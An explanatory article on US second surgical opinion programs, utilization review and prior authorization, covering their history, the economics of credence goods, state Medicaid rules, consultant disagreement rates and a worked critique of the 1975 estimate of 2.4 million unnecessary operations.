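# Second opinions, utilization review and prior authorization as checks on expert recommendations

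## Why outsiders check what doctors recommend

In second surgical opinion programs, utilization review and prior authorization, somebody other than the treating doctor checks a recommendation for medical care. A second surgical opinion program has another doctor examine the patient before an elective operation, which is one that the surgeon can schedule in advance, though the patient may still need it. In utilization review, the payer (an insurer, an employer or a government program), or a firm working for the payer, judges case by case whether care is appropriate. Prior authorization is utilization review that must end in approval before the payer will cover the service.

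These checks became common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989), a committee study of review by payers, the United Mine Workers union tried to require second opinions in the 1950s but failed because organized medicine resisted. The Store Workers Health and Welfare Fund succeeded in the 1970s, working with doctors at Cornell University Medical College in New York. Congress then authorized trials in Medicare, the federal program for the elderly, and Medicaid, the program for some of the poor, partly because a subcommittee had estimated that there were more than 2 million unnecessary operations a year.

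Prior approval spread later and faster. In a 1983 survey, 14 percent of corporate benefit plans required it for nonemergency hospital admissions; in a 1988 survey, 95 of 100 large firms had such a program. The Institute of Medicine names rising costs as the most obvious reason. Health care spending rose from 5.9 percent of the gross national product in 1965 to 11.1 percent in 1987, and payers had come to believe that much of this care was unnecessary.

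### What the patient cannot judge

A patient who is told they need an operation is buying advice, and it is hard for a buyer to judge what advice is worth. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in the *American Economic Review* in 1963 that a buyer who knew enough to value a piece of information would already have it. The doctor knows far more than the patient about what a treatment will do, and both of them know this. The patient also cannot try the treatment first. People learn about most things they buy by buying them repeatedly, but few people have the same severe illness often enough to learn much from it.

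Economists call services like medical treatment credence goods, a term that dates from Darby and Karni (1973). The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot tell even afterwards whether the seller provided it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that the customer can observe only whether the problem is still there. If it is gone, the customer cannot tell whether the treatment was the right one or more than they needed, because both feel the same. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, notes that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix functions just as well as one who has lost a diseased appendix. A good recovery is therefore poor evidence that the operation was necessary, and satisfied patients are poor evidence that their surgeon recommends well.

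Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish between experts providing too little (undertreatment), providing too much (overtreatment), and charging for something the customer never received (overcharging). Checking recommendations helps mainly against overtreatment, because a reviewer sees the operation a doctor has proposed but is much less likely to notice one the doctor should have proposed.

Overtreatment is more common in some trades and places than in others, and to measure it, researchers need a patient whose true condition they already know. Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, in *Credence goods in the literature* (2020), report that the dentists worked in Switzerland and that 50 of them recommended treatment. Dentists recommended unnecessary treatment more often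 when the patient appeared to be of lower social and economic status. The experiment recorded what the dentists advised but not why, so it can't distinguish dentists who lied from those who honestly misjudged a tooth.

Researchers have also tested whether people who know more medicine have fewer operations. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, Domenighetti and colleagues found that ordinary patients had a third more operations, across seven major types, than doctors and their families. But in a 1974 American comparison, Bunker and Brown found that doctors' families had as many operations as other professional families, or more. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, a review of this research, warns that such groups may also differ in health, in the prices they pay and in how much care they want. The comparisons therefore cannot show how much patients' lack of medical knowledge affects the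 number of operations they have.

### Who gains from doing more, and who pays

A patient's ignorance would matter less if the doctor had nothing to gain from the advice. Arrow writes that doctors, unlike businessmen, are expected to advise on further treatment without self-interest. Fee-for-service payment, in which the doctor is paid for each service, strains that expectation because a surgeon who recommends an operation and then performs it earns more than one who recommends waiting. Capitation, a fixed sum per patient regardless of how much care the patient receives, reverses the incentive. Johnson cites several studies in which doctors on capitation spent less time with patients and gave them less care.

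There is good evidence that doctors respond to what they can earn. Yip found that when Medicare cut certain surgical fees in 1990, the affected heart surgeons operated more on both privately insured and Medicare patients, and on average recovered 70 percent of the income that the cuts would have cost them. Owning equipment has a similar effect. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study of Medicare data from 1999 to 2005 in which Baker found that doctors other than radiologists ordered many more MRI scans once they acquired scanners and could bill for the scans themselves.

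Economists use the term "supplier-induced demand" for care that patients accept because the expert who sells it recommends it, but would decline if they knew what the expert knows. Johnson's strict definition requires doctors to act against their own view of the patient's best interests, which excludes honest mistakes. Economists dispute the size of the effect. Fuchs estimated in 1978 that 10 percent more surgeons in an area led to about 3 percent more operations, but Dranove and Wehner later showed that a similar method makes extra obstetricians appear to cause extra births. Doctors can also recommend too much care because they sincerely believe it helps. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues attribute 12 percent of Medicare spending to doctors' beliefs that clinical evidence does not support. Few of the doctors they surveyed reported making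 recent decisions purely for money.

How well a check works depends on the source of the error. A reviewer who earns nothing from the operation doesn't share the first surgeon's financial motive. But if surgeons generally overrate the operation, the reviewer may well overrate it too.

Insurance weakens the one remaining restraint, the patient's reluctance to pay. A patient facing the whole bill has a reason to ask whether an operation is worth it, even without the knowledge to answer. That reason is much weaker when an insurer pays most of the bill. Insurance can also weaken the doctor's restraint. In *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, an experiment with private doctors in South Africa, doctors prescribed no greater volume of unnecessary treatment when they did not bear its cost, but they chose more expensive drugs than when they paid for the treatment themselves.

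Neither the doctor nor the patient has much reason to keep the insurer's bill down. Insurers had always relied on doctors to certify that treatment was necessary. Arrow called this "a far from perfect check" because nobody controlled the doctors, who might prescribe more for their own convenience or to please the patient. He expected direct control by institutions to replace market forces.

A more radical remedy would be to separate diagnosis from treatment, so that whoever says what the patient needs never sells it. Many countries do this with drugs, which doctors prescribe and pharmacists sell. Emons notes that separation, like consulting several experts, wastes money when one expert can diagnose and repair together more cheaply than two can separately, as when the surgeon has already opened the abdomen. Elective surgery is better suited to a second look than that example, because the surgeon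 recommends the operation before cutting. The checks that American payers adopted leave diagnosis and treatment with the same doctor but have someone else review the recommendation.

### Three checks compared

*Control over the Utilization of Medical Services* (Stuart and Stockton, 1973) classified controls by when they applied, whether they required a judgment about the appropriateness of treatment, and who applied them to whom. Stuart and Stockton thought the controls that required such a judgment were among the most controversial in medicine. Second opinions, utilization review and prior authorization all require one, but they differ in who makes it, what evidence it is based on, and what consequences it has.

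| | Second surgical opinion program | Utilization review | Prior authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Another doctor | A nurse or doctor working for the payer, or for a firm that the payer hires | The payer's own reviewers, or a firm that the payer hires |
| What does the reviewer see? | The patient, usually with the medical records | Records, or an account from the doctor's office or the hospital | A request form, with records where the payer asks for them |
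| When? | Before an elective operation | Before, during or after treatment | Before treatment |
| Who has the final say? | The patient | The payer, on payment | The payer, on coverage |
| What follows a "no"? | The patient can seek a third opinion, decline the operation or have it anyway; the plan usually still pays | The payer may refuse or reduce payment; the doctor can change the plan of care or contest the decision | The payer does not cover the service; the patient can appeal, pay, accept another treatment or go without |

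Two illustrative cases from the Institute of Medicine show how utilization review worked in the 1980s. Greta Harrison's surgeon planned to remove her gallbladder and to admit her two days beforehand. The reviewer accepted the operation and the hospital stay, but pointed out that she lived in the same town and could have her tests as an outpatient. The surgeon agreed to admit her on the day of surgery. Michael Travers was in the hospital after a heart attack, and the review organization called every third day to ask whether he still needed to be there. His doctor never had to change the treatment but resented the red tape, and Travers worried about the bill.

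The reviewer did not examine the patient in either case. Such reviewers compare an account of the patient with the payer's standard of medical necessity, a written rule for whether a service is justified for a given patient. Some people use "medical necessity" to mean only the clinical need for a procedure, while others include the place and length of care, which the reviewer questioned in Harrison's case.

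The most important difference among the checks is the effect of the reviewer's answer. A second opinion gives the patient more information, but even when one surgeon recommends an operation and another advises against it, the patient still chooses. Medicare's *Getting a second opinion before surgery* tells patients that they decide whether and when to have surgery. Prior authorization determines whether the payer will cover the operation. A refusal does not forbid the operation, but it may have the same effect for a patient who cannot afford it. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a refusal as a catch-22 for the patient, with the treating doctor saying one thing and the payer's consultant another. The patient must either go ahead and bear the financial penalty or settle for less treatment.

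Some plans tie payment to a second opinion. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Reduction of benefits where no second opinion obtained* (2023) allows a group insurance policy to pay less of the surgeon's charges if the patient has an elective operation without a second or third opinion confirming the need for it, provided that the second-opinion program offers those opinions free. Under such a policy, a patient whose second surgeon advises against the operation can still get full benefits if a third surgeon confirms the need for it. The Institute of Medicine found that by the late 1980s, payers were increasingly using review before admission to identify doubtful cases and sending only those patients for a second opinion.

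### Four questions to ask of any check

Whether a check of this kind does any good depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is the reviewer accurate?
2. Does review change behavior?
3. Whom does the reviewer serve?
4. Is the review worth its cost?

A reviewer can reject a recommendation that was right (a false rejection) or approve one that was wrong (a missed case). A stricter standard tends to produce more false rejections and fewer missed cases, and a looser one does the reverse. Both errors are hard to count because the outcome seldom shows whether the treatment was necessary, which is also why the patient needed help in the first place.

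An accurate review is of little use if nobody acts on it. Patients may ignore a second opinion, and doctors may learn which words get a request approved. But review may also have a large effect even when few requests are refused. The Institute of Medicine found in 1989 that refusals to authorize a service in advance appeared to be rare, so any large effect on spending had to come from something else, such as negotiation over the details or the sentinel effect, in which experts change what they recommend because they know they will be reviewed.

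A reviewer who is independent of the doctor may still not represent the patient's interests. In utilization review, the reviewer answers to the employer, insurer or other body that pays for the care. A doctor paid fee-for-service earns more by doing more, while the payer saves money, at least in the short run, by covering less. The patient wants the care that is right for them, which may not be quite what either the doctor or the payer wants.

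Review requires paying reviewers, takes up the time of the doctors and clerks who answer them, and harms patients through delays and false rejections. It also saves money and spares patients harm when it prevents unnecessary operations. To estimate the savings, an evaluator has to work out what doctors would have done without review, and the Institute of Medicine committee found the evidence limited. Private review firms had a commercial reason to keep their results from competitors, and the committee met considerable reluctance to publish even favorable results.

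## How second surgical opinion programs worked

Work at Cornell produced the first large second opinion program in the United States. Its director, the physician Eugene McCarthy, described it to Congress at a hearing recorded in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985). McCarthy dated the work to 1970, while Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) wrote in a research review that insurers had used such programs since 1972. Health Perspectives (1976), a consumer newsletter, praised two unions for starting programs, one mandatory and one voluntary.

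In a voluntary program, the health plan pays for a second opinion if the patient asks for one. A mandatory program requires the patient to get a second opinion before certain operations, but not to follow it. Patients who skip the consultation lose some or all of their coverage for the operation.

State governments adopted mandatory programs for Medicaid. Massachusetts began in 1977 with eight operations and Michigan in 1980 with seven. Both lists included hysterectomy and the removal of tonsils, gallbladders, hemorrhoids and torn knee cartilage. Massachusetts also included operations on the nose, varicose veins and spinal discs, while Michigan included hernia repair and dilation and curettage, a scraping of the lining of the uterus. Employers were adopting mandatory programs too, and McCarthy estimated in 1985 that 15 to 20 million people had one in their health benefits.

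### One patient, from recommendation to decision

If a gynecologist recommends a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) to a woman on Medicaid in New Jersey, what happens next depends on the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Second opinion program for elective surgical procedures*, which was still among the state's regulations in September 2024.

Her gynecologist's recommendation triggers the requirement because hysterectomy is on the program's list. The list also includes spinal fusion, laminectomy (the removal of part of a vertebra) and, for adults, the repair of common hernias. If the gynecologist had told her she did not need surgery, the program would have done nothing. Private plans could have the same gap. An executive of the Dana Corporation, an Ohio company, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that the company's plan provided no second opinion for an employee whose first doctor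 had advised against surgery.

The patient can skip the consultation if her case is urgent, meaning that delay could significantly threaten her health or life. The surgeon decides whether the case is urgent and must attach a statement to the claim explaining why. The exemption therefore depends on the judgment of the doctor whose recommendation is under review, though Medicaid can check the statement.

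Payers who screened the paperwork first could spare patients with clear but non-urgent cases a second consultation. Patients who lived far from another surgeon were harder to accommodate. An official of the agency that ran Medicare told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that patients in Smith Center, Kansas, would have to travel 75 miles to Hays for a second surgeon's opinion. The committee's chairman, John Heinz, answered that the program he had in mind would include a hardship waiver.

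If no exemption applies, the woman gets a consultant through Medicaid's referral service. A consultation that her gynecologist arranges does not count, so the gynecologist cannot send her to a sympathetic colleague. New Jersey accepts a second opinion from outside the service only if another insurer arranged and paid for it. The regulation also suggests waiting for the second opinion before scheduling the operation, because Medicaid will refuse the claim if the surgeon operates before then.

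Unlike a utilization reviewer, the consultant examined the patient. The consultant could start from the first doctor's test results, but McCarthy called their quality "a mixed bag" and said that consultants often repeated a test, such as a gallbladder study, and got a clearer answer. A consultant who disagreed with the first surgeon might therefore have had better information, not just a different view of when to operate.

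When the two doctors disagreed, Massachusetts used third consultants and the Cornell programs offered a free third opinion, but few patients accepted Cornell's offer. McCarthy told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that his group had monitored more than 128,000 second opinions and fewer than 500 third ones. He also said consultants disagreed with the first surgeon at least 14 percent of the time. At that rate there would have been about 18,000 disagreements, so fewer than 3 percent of the patients who got conflicting advice asked for a third opinion. McCarthy thought patients were satisfied with two opinions. Alternatively, patients whose plan would pay for the operation either way may have decided that a third opinion was not worth the trouble.

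The woman then decides whether to have the hysterectomy. New Jersey Medicaid pays for it whether or not the consultant supported it. But if she skipped the consultation without an exemption, Medicaid pays neither the surgeon nor the hospital, so both have a strong reason to make sure she goes.

### Who could be a consultant, and what a "no" meant

A consultant may have financial reasons to agree with the first surgeon. Consultants who are allowed to perform the operation can earn a fee by finding it necessary, and those who share a practice with the first surgeon may also gain from it. Larry Penberthy, a Seattle engineer whose cardiologist had pressed him to have heart bypass surgery within ten days, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that he had once received a second opinion from a working partner of the first doctor. The American Association of Retired Persons wanted any Medicare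 second opinion program to bar consultants from having financial ties to the referring doctor and from performing the surgery.

States differed on these safeguards. *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the Office of Inspector General of the federal Department of Health and Human Services, compares the fourteen state programs that existed in 1990. Seven states barred consultants from performing the operation, six allowed it, and Oregon had no policy. Eleven states restricted business ties between the two doctors. Seven states chose consultants from a standing panel, and six states required consultants to be certified in their specialty or eligible for certification. Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey and Colorado imposed all of these restrictions, while Missouri and Tennessee imposed none.

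Barring consultants from operating protects their independence, but a patient who comes to trust the consultant more than the first surgeon cannot ask the consultant to do the operation.

States also differed on whether they paid for an operation that the second opinion did not support. Nine of the fourteen, including Massachusetts and Michigan, still paid. The other five paid only if the second opinion confirmed the need for surgery, so their programs amounted to prior authorization with a physical examination.

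Penalties for skipping the consultation also varied. Ten states paid nothing toward the surgery. Pennsylvania paid the surgeon and the hospital half their normal rates, and Tennessee, Washington and Wisconsin paid the hospital but not the surgeon. Private employers' penalties could be smaller. Dana's plan covered 80 percent of the cost for an employee who had surgery without a second opinion, and the full cost for one who got a second opinion first.

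Programs varied most in their choice of operations. Washington required a second opinion for two operations, Colorado and Indiana for 27 each, and Oregon for every elective inpatient operation. Nine states told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had chosen frequent and expensive operations. Few later checked whether their choices still made sense, and some lists had not changed since the early 1980s, but Colorado reviewed its list every year, looking at changes in doctors' habits and at new technology.

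### How often consultants disagreed

The nonconfirmation rate, the share of second opinions that did not support the operation, drew attention to these programs. It measures disagreement and does not prove that the first surgeon was wrong. McCarthy and Widmer (1974) published the first well-known results, from 1,356 union members who had chosen to get a second opinion through the Cornell programs.

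Two papers examined the mandatory Massachusetts Medicaid program. Gertman and colleagues (1980) followed its first year in metropolitan Boston, where 77.2 percent of the 2,060 patients referred for second opinions took part. Some of the others may have decided against surgery and so no longer had a reason to see a consultant. Martin and colleagues (1982) reported rates for individual operations as well as for the program as a whole.

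*Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997) reviewed the records of 5,601 consultations in 1993 and 1994 for members of Local 32B-J, a service employees' union. The table compares its results with figures from the 1985 hearing and the state Medicaid programs.

| Program | How patients entered | Nonconfirmation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell union programs, early 1970s | Self-selected | About 24% | McCarthy and Widmer |
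| Massachusetts Medicaid, metropolitan Boston, first year | Mandatory | 7.7% of participants, after a second or third opinion | Gertman and colleagues |
| Massachusetts Medicaid | Mandatory | 14.5% | Martin and colleagues |
| Michigan auto workers, 1975–1982 | Voluntary | 30% | McCarthy, to the Senate Special Committee on Aging |
| Cornell's mandatory programs, to 1985 | Mandatory | 14–18% | McCarthy, to the Senate Special Committee on Aging |
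| Eight state Medicaid programs, about 1990 | Mandatory | 0.59–10.6%, average 4.9% | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| Local 32B-J, 1993–1994 | Union program | 9% | Worner and colleagues |

Official summaries sometimes differ from the original papers. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, for example, gives the rate McCarthy reported in 1974 as 18.7 percent.

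The rates vary partly because the programs saw different kinds of patients. Patients who choose to see a second surgeon are more likely to have doubts already, and may also tend to have weaker cases for surgery. The two self-selected groups in the table have the highest rates, so neither is a good guide to what would happen if second opinions were mandatory for every patient.

How often consultants disagreed also depended on the operation. In Massachusetts, Martin and colleagues found that consultants failed to confirm 4 percent of gallbladder removals but 26 percent of disc operations. Owens-Illinois, an Ohio manufacturer, required second opinions for 13 operations. An executive of another company told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that Owens-Illinois's consultants disagreed in about 40 percent of breast and back cases and half of varicose vein cases, but in only 10 to 20 percent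 of hysterectomies and gallbladder operations. Worner and colleagues found the highest rate of disagreement, 41 percent, in plastic and reconstructive surgery, followed by 22 percent in gynecology. A program could therefore raise its overall rate of disagreement just by dropping the operations on which surgeons usually agree.

Consultants may also have been less willing to oppose an operation if the patient would then lose coverage for it. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's comparison, the five states where consultants opposed surgery most often all paid for it anyway. The three where they opposed it least often, Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota, did not. Surgeons in those three states may also have been more careful about what they recommended. But Oregon reviewed every elective inpatient operation, including many that few surgeons would dispute, and that alone would lower its rate of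 opposition. Eight states with different lists of operations are too few to separate these explanations.

A consultant who supported the operation could still change the plan. In January 1985, McCarthy's group announced results from a national network of 24,000 consulting surgeons. The consultants confirmed five out of six operations, but in 17 percent of the confirmed cases, the patient could have had the operation in an outpatient facility instead of a hospital.

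### Why so few patients asked on their own

Voluntary programs reached very few people. In 1977 the federal government began a national campaign to encourage second opinions, with publicity, referral centers and a toll-free line. The line received about 1,000 calls a month nationwide, according to staff of the Senate Special Committee on Aging.

Medicare also ran trials in New York and Michigan starting in 1978, waiving the patient's share of the consultant's fee. In New York, 1,763 Medicare patients asked for a second opinion in a year when 142,000 had surgery, or 1.2 percent. In Michigan, 116 asked, compared with about 44,000 operations, or 0.3 percent. Abt Associates, a research firm that evaluated the trials for the government, considered only patients whose doctors had recommended elective surgery and found that no more than 2 percent of them got a second opinion. McCarthy gave a similar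 range, 1 to 3 percent, for the voluntary programs he had studied.

Witnesses at the hearing thought that patients rarely sought voluntary second opinions because they were afraid of offending their doctors. The consultant's fee cannot explain the low use, since the second opinion was free in the Medicare trials. Norman Harberger, a vice president of the Philadelphia company Rohm & Haas, said that employees very rarely used its voluntary benefit because they did not want to seem to question their doctor's competence. He thought doctors minded much less than patients supposed. One union had negotiated a mandatory program with the company, and its leaders told the company that members were far more comfortable asking for a second opinion when they could say that the insurance required it.

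Patients may also be too frightened, or too unsure of the medicine, to challenge a recommendation. Penberthy described the cardiologist as an authority figure who used unfamiliar vocabulary and could make a patient afraid of dying. HHS inspector general Richard Kusserow told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that older patients found official procedures intimidating and needed to talk to somebody in person, so leaflets and advertisements did little to help them. Both the employers and Kusserow wanted mandatory programs, so they had a reason to stress problems that a requirement would fix. Some patients may simply have been content with their surgeon's advice.

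The requirement clearly raised participation. More than three-quarters of the patients referred in Boston took part, compared with about 2 percent in the voluntary programs. The two figures do not have quite the same denominator, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

By the mid-1980s, many employers and insurers had mandatory second opinion programs. In a survey of 1,185 firms in early 1984, 28 percent already had a mandatory second opinion in their health plans and another 32 percent were considering one. The number of Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans with mandatory programs rose from 10 in 1982 to about 60 in 1985. Medicare has never made second opinions mandatory. Its *Second surgical opinions* tells patients that they pay 20 percent of the approved amount once they have met their deductible. Medicare covers a third opinion on the same terms if the first two differ.

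### What patients did after a "no"

McCarthy told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that his group had followed patients for up to five years, and that between two-thirds and almost 80 percent of those whose consultants had not supported surgery never had it. For the union program of the 1990s, Worner and colleagues searched the insurance claims of the 490 patients whose consultants had disagreed with the first surgeon and found that 62 percent had no operation in the next two years. The search would have missed any operation that the union's fund did not pay for.

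Patients on Medicaid were less likely to follow the consultant. In Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington, about half of those who received a "no" had the operation anyway, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. All three states still paid for surgery after a "no". Michigan ended its program in 1990 partly for this reason, the office reports.

How a consultant gives advice may matter as much as who pays. Thomas Graboys, a Harvard cardiologist, described to the Senate Special Committee on Aging 100 patients who came for a second opinion after another doctor had recommended heart bypass surgery. Graboys and his colleagues recommended the operation for 15 and drugs or other medical treatment for 85. Nine of those 85 chose surgery anyway. The team spent time explaining the disease to each patient. It also considered the patient's state of mind and home life, and would recommend surgery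 if it could not calm a family that feared the patient might die at any moment. These patients had sought the opinion themselves, so they were probably more willing to hear that they could avoid an operation than patients sent by an insurer.

Whether Michigan's result counts as a failure depends on the program's purpose. McCarthy said that the original aim was to improve the patient's decision, and Colorado and Pennsylvania told the HHS Office of Inspector General that educating patients was their main goal. If a woman hears both arguments and chooses the hysterectomy, the program has met that goal, but a state that wanted to pay for fewer operations has paid for a consultation without avoiding the surgery.

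It is also hard to know how many patients avoided surgery because of the consultant. Some people never have the operation their surgeon recommends, even without a second opinion, because they get better, lose their nerve or keep putting it off. Measuring the consultant's influence would require comparing these patients with similar ones who never saw a consultant. Lindsey and Newhouse found that every study they reviewed lacked a suitable comparison group, a full account of costs and outcomes, or enough time and scale, and some lacked more than one.

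The direct effect of second opinions was modest, even if consultants are credited with every operation that did not happen. In the union program that Worner and colleagues studied, about 5 of every 100 consultations ended with a "no" and no operation over the next two years. In Michigan, consultants did not confirm the need for surgery in 10.6 percent of cases, and half of those patients had surgery anyway, which also leaves about 5 in 100. McCarthy's higher rates imply between 9 and 14 in 100. Several states reported much larger declines in surgery after their programs began, but patients who changed their minds after seeing a consultant could account for only part of those declines.

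## What disagreement between two surgeons shows

When a consultant advises against an operation that a surgeon has recommended, either doctor may be wrong. The nonconfirmation rate includes operations the consultant wrongly rejected and omits unnecessary ones the consultant approved, so it is not a rate of unnecessary surgery.

To call a recommendation wrong, we need a standard for what the patient should have had. In *What Is Unnecessary Surgery?*, the economist Pauly (1979) proposed that an operation is unnecessary if its expected costs, including pain and risk, exceed its expected benefits. He wanted to weigh both as the patient would after learning everything the doctor knows. Real patients rarely know that much, so the standard relies on an imaginary patient, and a recommendation is wrong if that patient would turn it down.

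### How the errors add up

Suppose that a share q of surgeons' recommendations is wrong. Consultants reject a share s of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones. Then:

nonconfirmation rate = qs + (1 − q)f

The term qs is the wrong recommendations that consultants catch, and (1 − q)f is the false rejections.

Suppose 1,000 patients see a consultant, with q = 15%, s = 70% and f = 10%. The surgeons wrongly recommend surgery for 150 patients and rightly recommend it for 850. The consultants reject 105 of the 150 wrong recommendations and 85 of the 850 right ones. That makes 190 rejections, a nonconfirmation rate of 19 percent. Only 105 of the 190 rejected operations, or 55 percent, are unnecessary, and the consultants confirm another 45 unnecessary operations.

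These consultants are fairly good, since they wrongly reject only one in ten right recommendations. But there are almost six times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so even this low rate produces many false rejections.

Nor can anyone work backward from the nonconfirmation rate alone, because very different combinations of errors produce the same figure:

| Invented case | Wrong recommendations (q) | Wrong ones rejected (s) | Right ones rejected (f) | Nonconfirmation rate | Rejected operations that were wrong |
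|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons never err | 0% | n/a | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Both doctors err | 15% | 70% | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| Consultants never err | 19% | 100% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Consultants miss half the wrong recommendations | 38% | 50% | 0% | 19% | 100% |

The nonconfirmation rate equals the share of wrong recommendations only if second surgeons reject exactly as many correct recommendations as they confirm wrong ones, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

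Lindsey and Newhouse counted physician error among the factors that determine the value of a second opinion program. A consultant who wrongly opposes surgery may deprive the patient of an operation that would have helped. Wrongly endorsing surgery can also do harm, because a patient who hears the same bad advice twice may be more likely to take it. Officials at the agency that ran Medicare told colleagues in 1982 that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Greater New York had found that second opinions raised its costs for some procedures, because confirmation made patients more willing to have surgery. The agency testified to the Senate Special Committee on Aging that about 3 percent of participants in the Massachusetts Medicaid program decided against surgery after a consultant opposed it, but 1.3 percent had surgery that they would have declined without the program. Some of that 1.3 percent presumably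 needed the operation and so benefited from the second opinion, but the figures do not show how many.

### When both doctors make the same mistake

In the example, the consultants caught 70 percent of the surgeons' errors. They would catch far fewer if they had learned the same habits as the surgeons and overrated the same operations. If s falls to 20 percent while q and f stay the same, the consultants reject 30 of the 150 wrong recommendations and, as before, 85 of the 850 right ones. The nonconfirmation rate falls from 19 to 11.5 percent, and only 26 percent of the rejected recommendations are wrong.

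The surgeons are wrong exactly as often as before, but 120 unnecessary operations now pass review instead of 45. Somebody who saw only the nonconfirmation rate might think that the surgeons had improved. A low nonconfirmation rate may therefore mean either that surgeons recommend well or that consultants share their errors.

Larry Penberthy, the engineer who resisted heart bypass surgery, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that a second opinion was not enough, because the second doctor might follow the same "fad" or be the first one's working partner. He said five of six doctors overlooked two well-developed arteries, visible on the films of his heart, that carried blood around the blockages. One cardiologist had just heard a lecture on angioplasty, a way of widening a blocked artery from inside, and called him an ideal candidate for it without looking at the films. The cardiologist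 backed down after Penberthy wrote to explain why it would not work and a specialist agreed with Penberthy. This is one patient's own account, but if he was right, most of his extra opinions added very little.

Some states adopted rules against business ties between the two doctors, which keep a surgeon's partner from giving the second opinion. But two surgeons who have never met can still follow the same fad, since they may have trained at the same time and read the same journals.

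Surgeons who work near each other may also share local habits. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a history of a project that maps how medical care varies across the United States, describes John Wennberg's early research in Vermont. That research found large differences in surgery rates between areas, which patients' needs did not appear to explain. The history attributes the differences to doctors' uncertainty about when to use a service, which it traces to a lack of clinical trials. Staff of the Senate committee reported that surgeons in one part of Vermont performed hysterectomies 300 percent more often than surgeons in another. A woman advised to have a hysterectomy would probably find it easier to get a second surgeon to agree in the first area than in the other, but the second opinion would not show which area had the right rate.

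Consulting a third doctor helps if that doctor's errors are independent of the second doctor's. In the first example, the 190 patients whose doctors disagreed could see a third doctor who is as accurate as the second. The third doctor would also reject about 74 of the 105 wrong recommendations and 8 or 9 of the 85 right ones. About 90 percent of the operations that both doctors rejected would then be wrong, compared with 55 percent of those the second doctor rejected. But the third doctor would side with the surgeon on about 30 operations that the second doctor had correctly rejected. If the same cases tend to mislead the second and third doctors, the gain is smaller and could disappear.

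### The estimate of 2.4 million unnecessary operations

The best-known use of a nonconfirmation rate was in Congress. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, chaired by John Moss of California, held hearings from July to September 1975, published as *Getting ready for national health insurance, unnecessary surgery* (1975). The subcommittee then estimated that American surgeons had performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations in 1974, which cost $3.9 billion and led to 11,900 deaths.

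The subcommittee started from McCarthy and Widmer's work in New York City, where consultants in a union health plan's mandatory second-opinion program did not confirm 17.6 percent of recommendations for surgery. It applied that rate to the whole country. Its figure of 2.4 million operations implies a national total of about 13.6 million, and its figure of 11,900 deaths implies about 5 deaths per 1,000 among the 2.4 million patients.

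This calculation treats every operation that a consultant rejected as unnecessary and every operation that a consultant confirmed as necessary. In terms of the formula, it sets s at 100 percent and f at zero. Rearranging the formula shows how much depends on that choice. If n is the nonconfirmation rate, then:

q = (n − f) / (s − f)

If n is 17.6 percent and the error rates are those from the first example (s = 70%, f = 10%), 12.7 percent of recommendations were wrong, or about 1.7 million operations. If the consultants falsely rejected 15 percent of the right recommendations instead of 10, the figure drops to 4.7 percent, or about 640,000 operations. If they caught only half of the wrong recommendations and falsely rejected 5 percent of the right ones, it rises to 28 percent, or 3.8 million. These error rates are invented, but all of them are more plausible than the subcommittee's assumption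 that consultants are perfect.

The estimate of deaths is even less certain, because it also depends on which operations were unnecessary, and some operations were much riskier than others. In Medicare figures for 1979 and 1980, compiled by the Senate committee's staff, 33 in 10,000 patients aged 65 to 74 died within a month and a half of cataract surgery, compared with 571 in 10,000 after heart bypass surgery. Some of those patients would have died in that time without an operation.

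Pauly objected to the projection partly because New York City had a much higher rate of surgery than the country as a whole, so its share of unnecessary operations may have been higher too. He also objected that the consultants had seen only patients whose surgeons recommended an operation. They might have recommended surgery for some of the others, and the subcommittee had no way to count such cases. A later Brazilian study, *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, had the same limitation. Its review board saw patients only if two earlier reviewers both recommended surgery or disagreed. The researchers accepted that the board might have recommended surgery for some of the other patients, though they thought this unlikely.

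Pauly's main objection was that second opinion programs "are nothing more than opinion surveys." The experts at the House hearings didn't offer a precise definition of unnecessary surgery, and nobody asked them for one. One of them, Sidney Wolfe, sometimes counted operations as unnecessary if a second consultant did not recommend them, which makes the nonconfirmation rate a correct measure of unnecessary surgery by definition. Pauly was struck by how little the doctors disagreed, because other research on doctors' judgments had led him to expect more disagreement.

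McCarthy later offered a lower figure, counting only the patients who were advised against surgery and then did not have it. They made up 11 percent of all referrals, and according to Pauly, McCarthy seemed to tell Congress that they would have had "surplus surgery" without the program. But about 15 percent of the patients whose consultants supported surgery had not had it either. If the patients advised against surgery would have gone without it at that same rate anyway, the consultants' advice explains the lack of surgery in only 8 or 9 percent of referrals. Pauly thought they would probably have gone without it at a higher rate, which would reduce the figure further. The fact that patients followed the advice also does not show that it was right.

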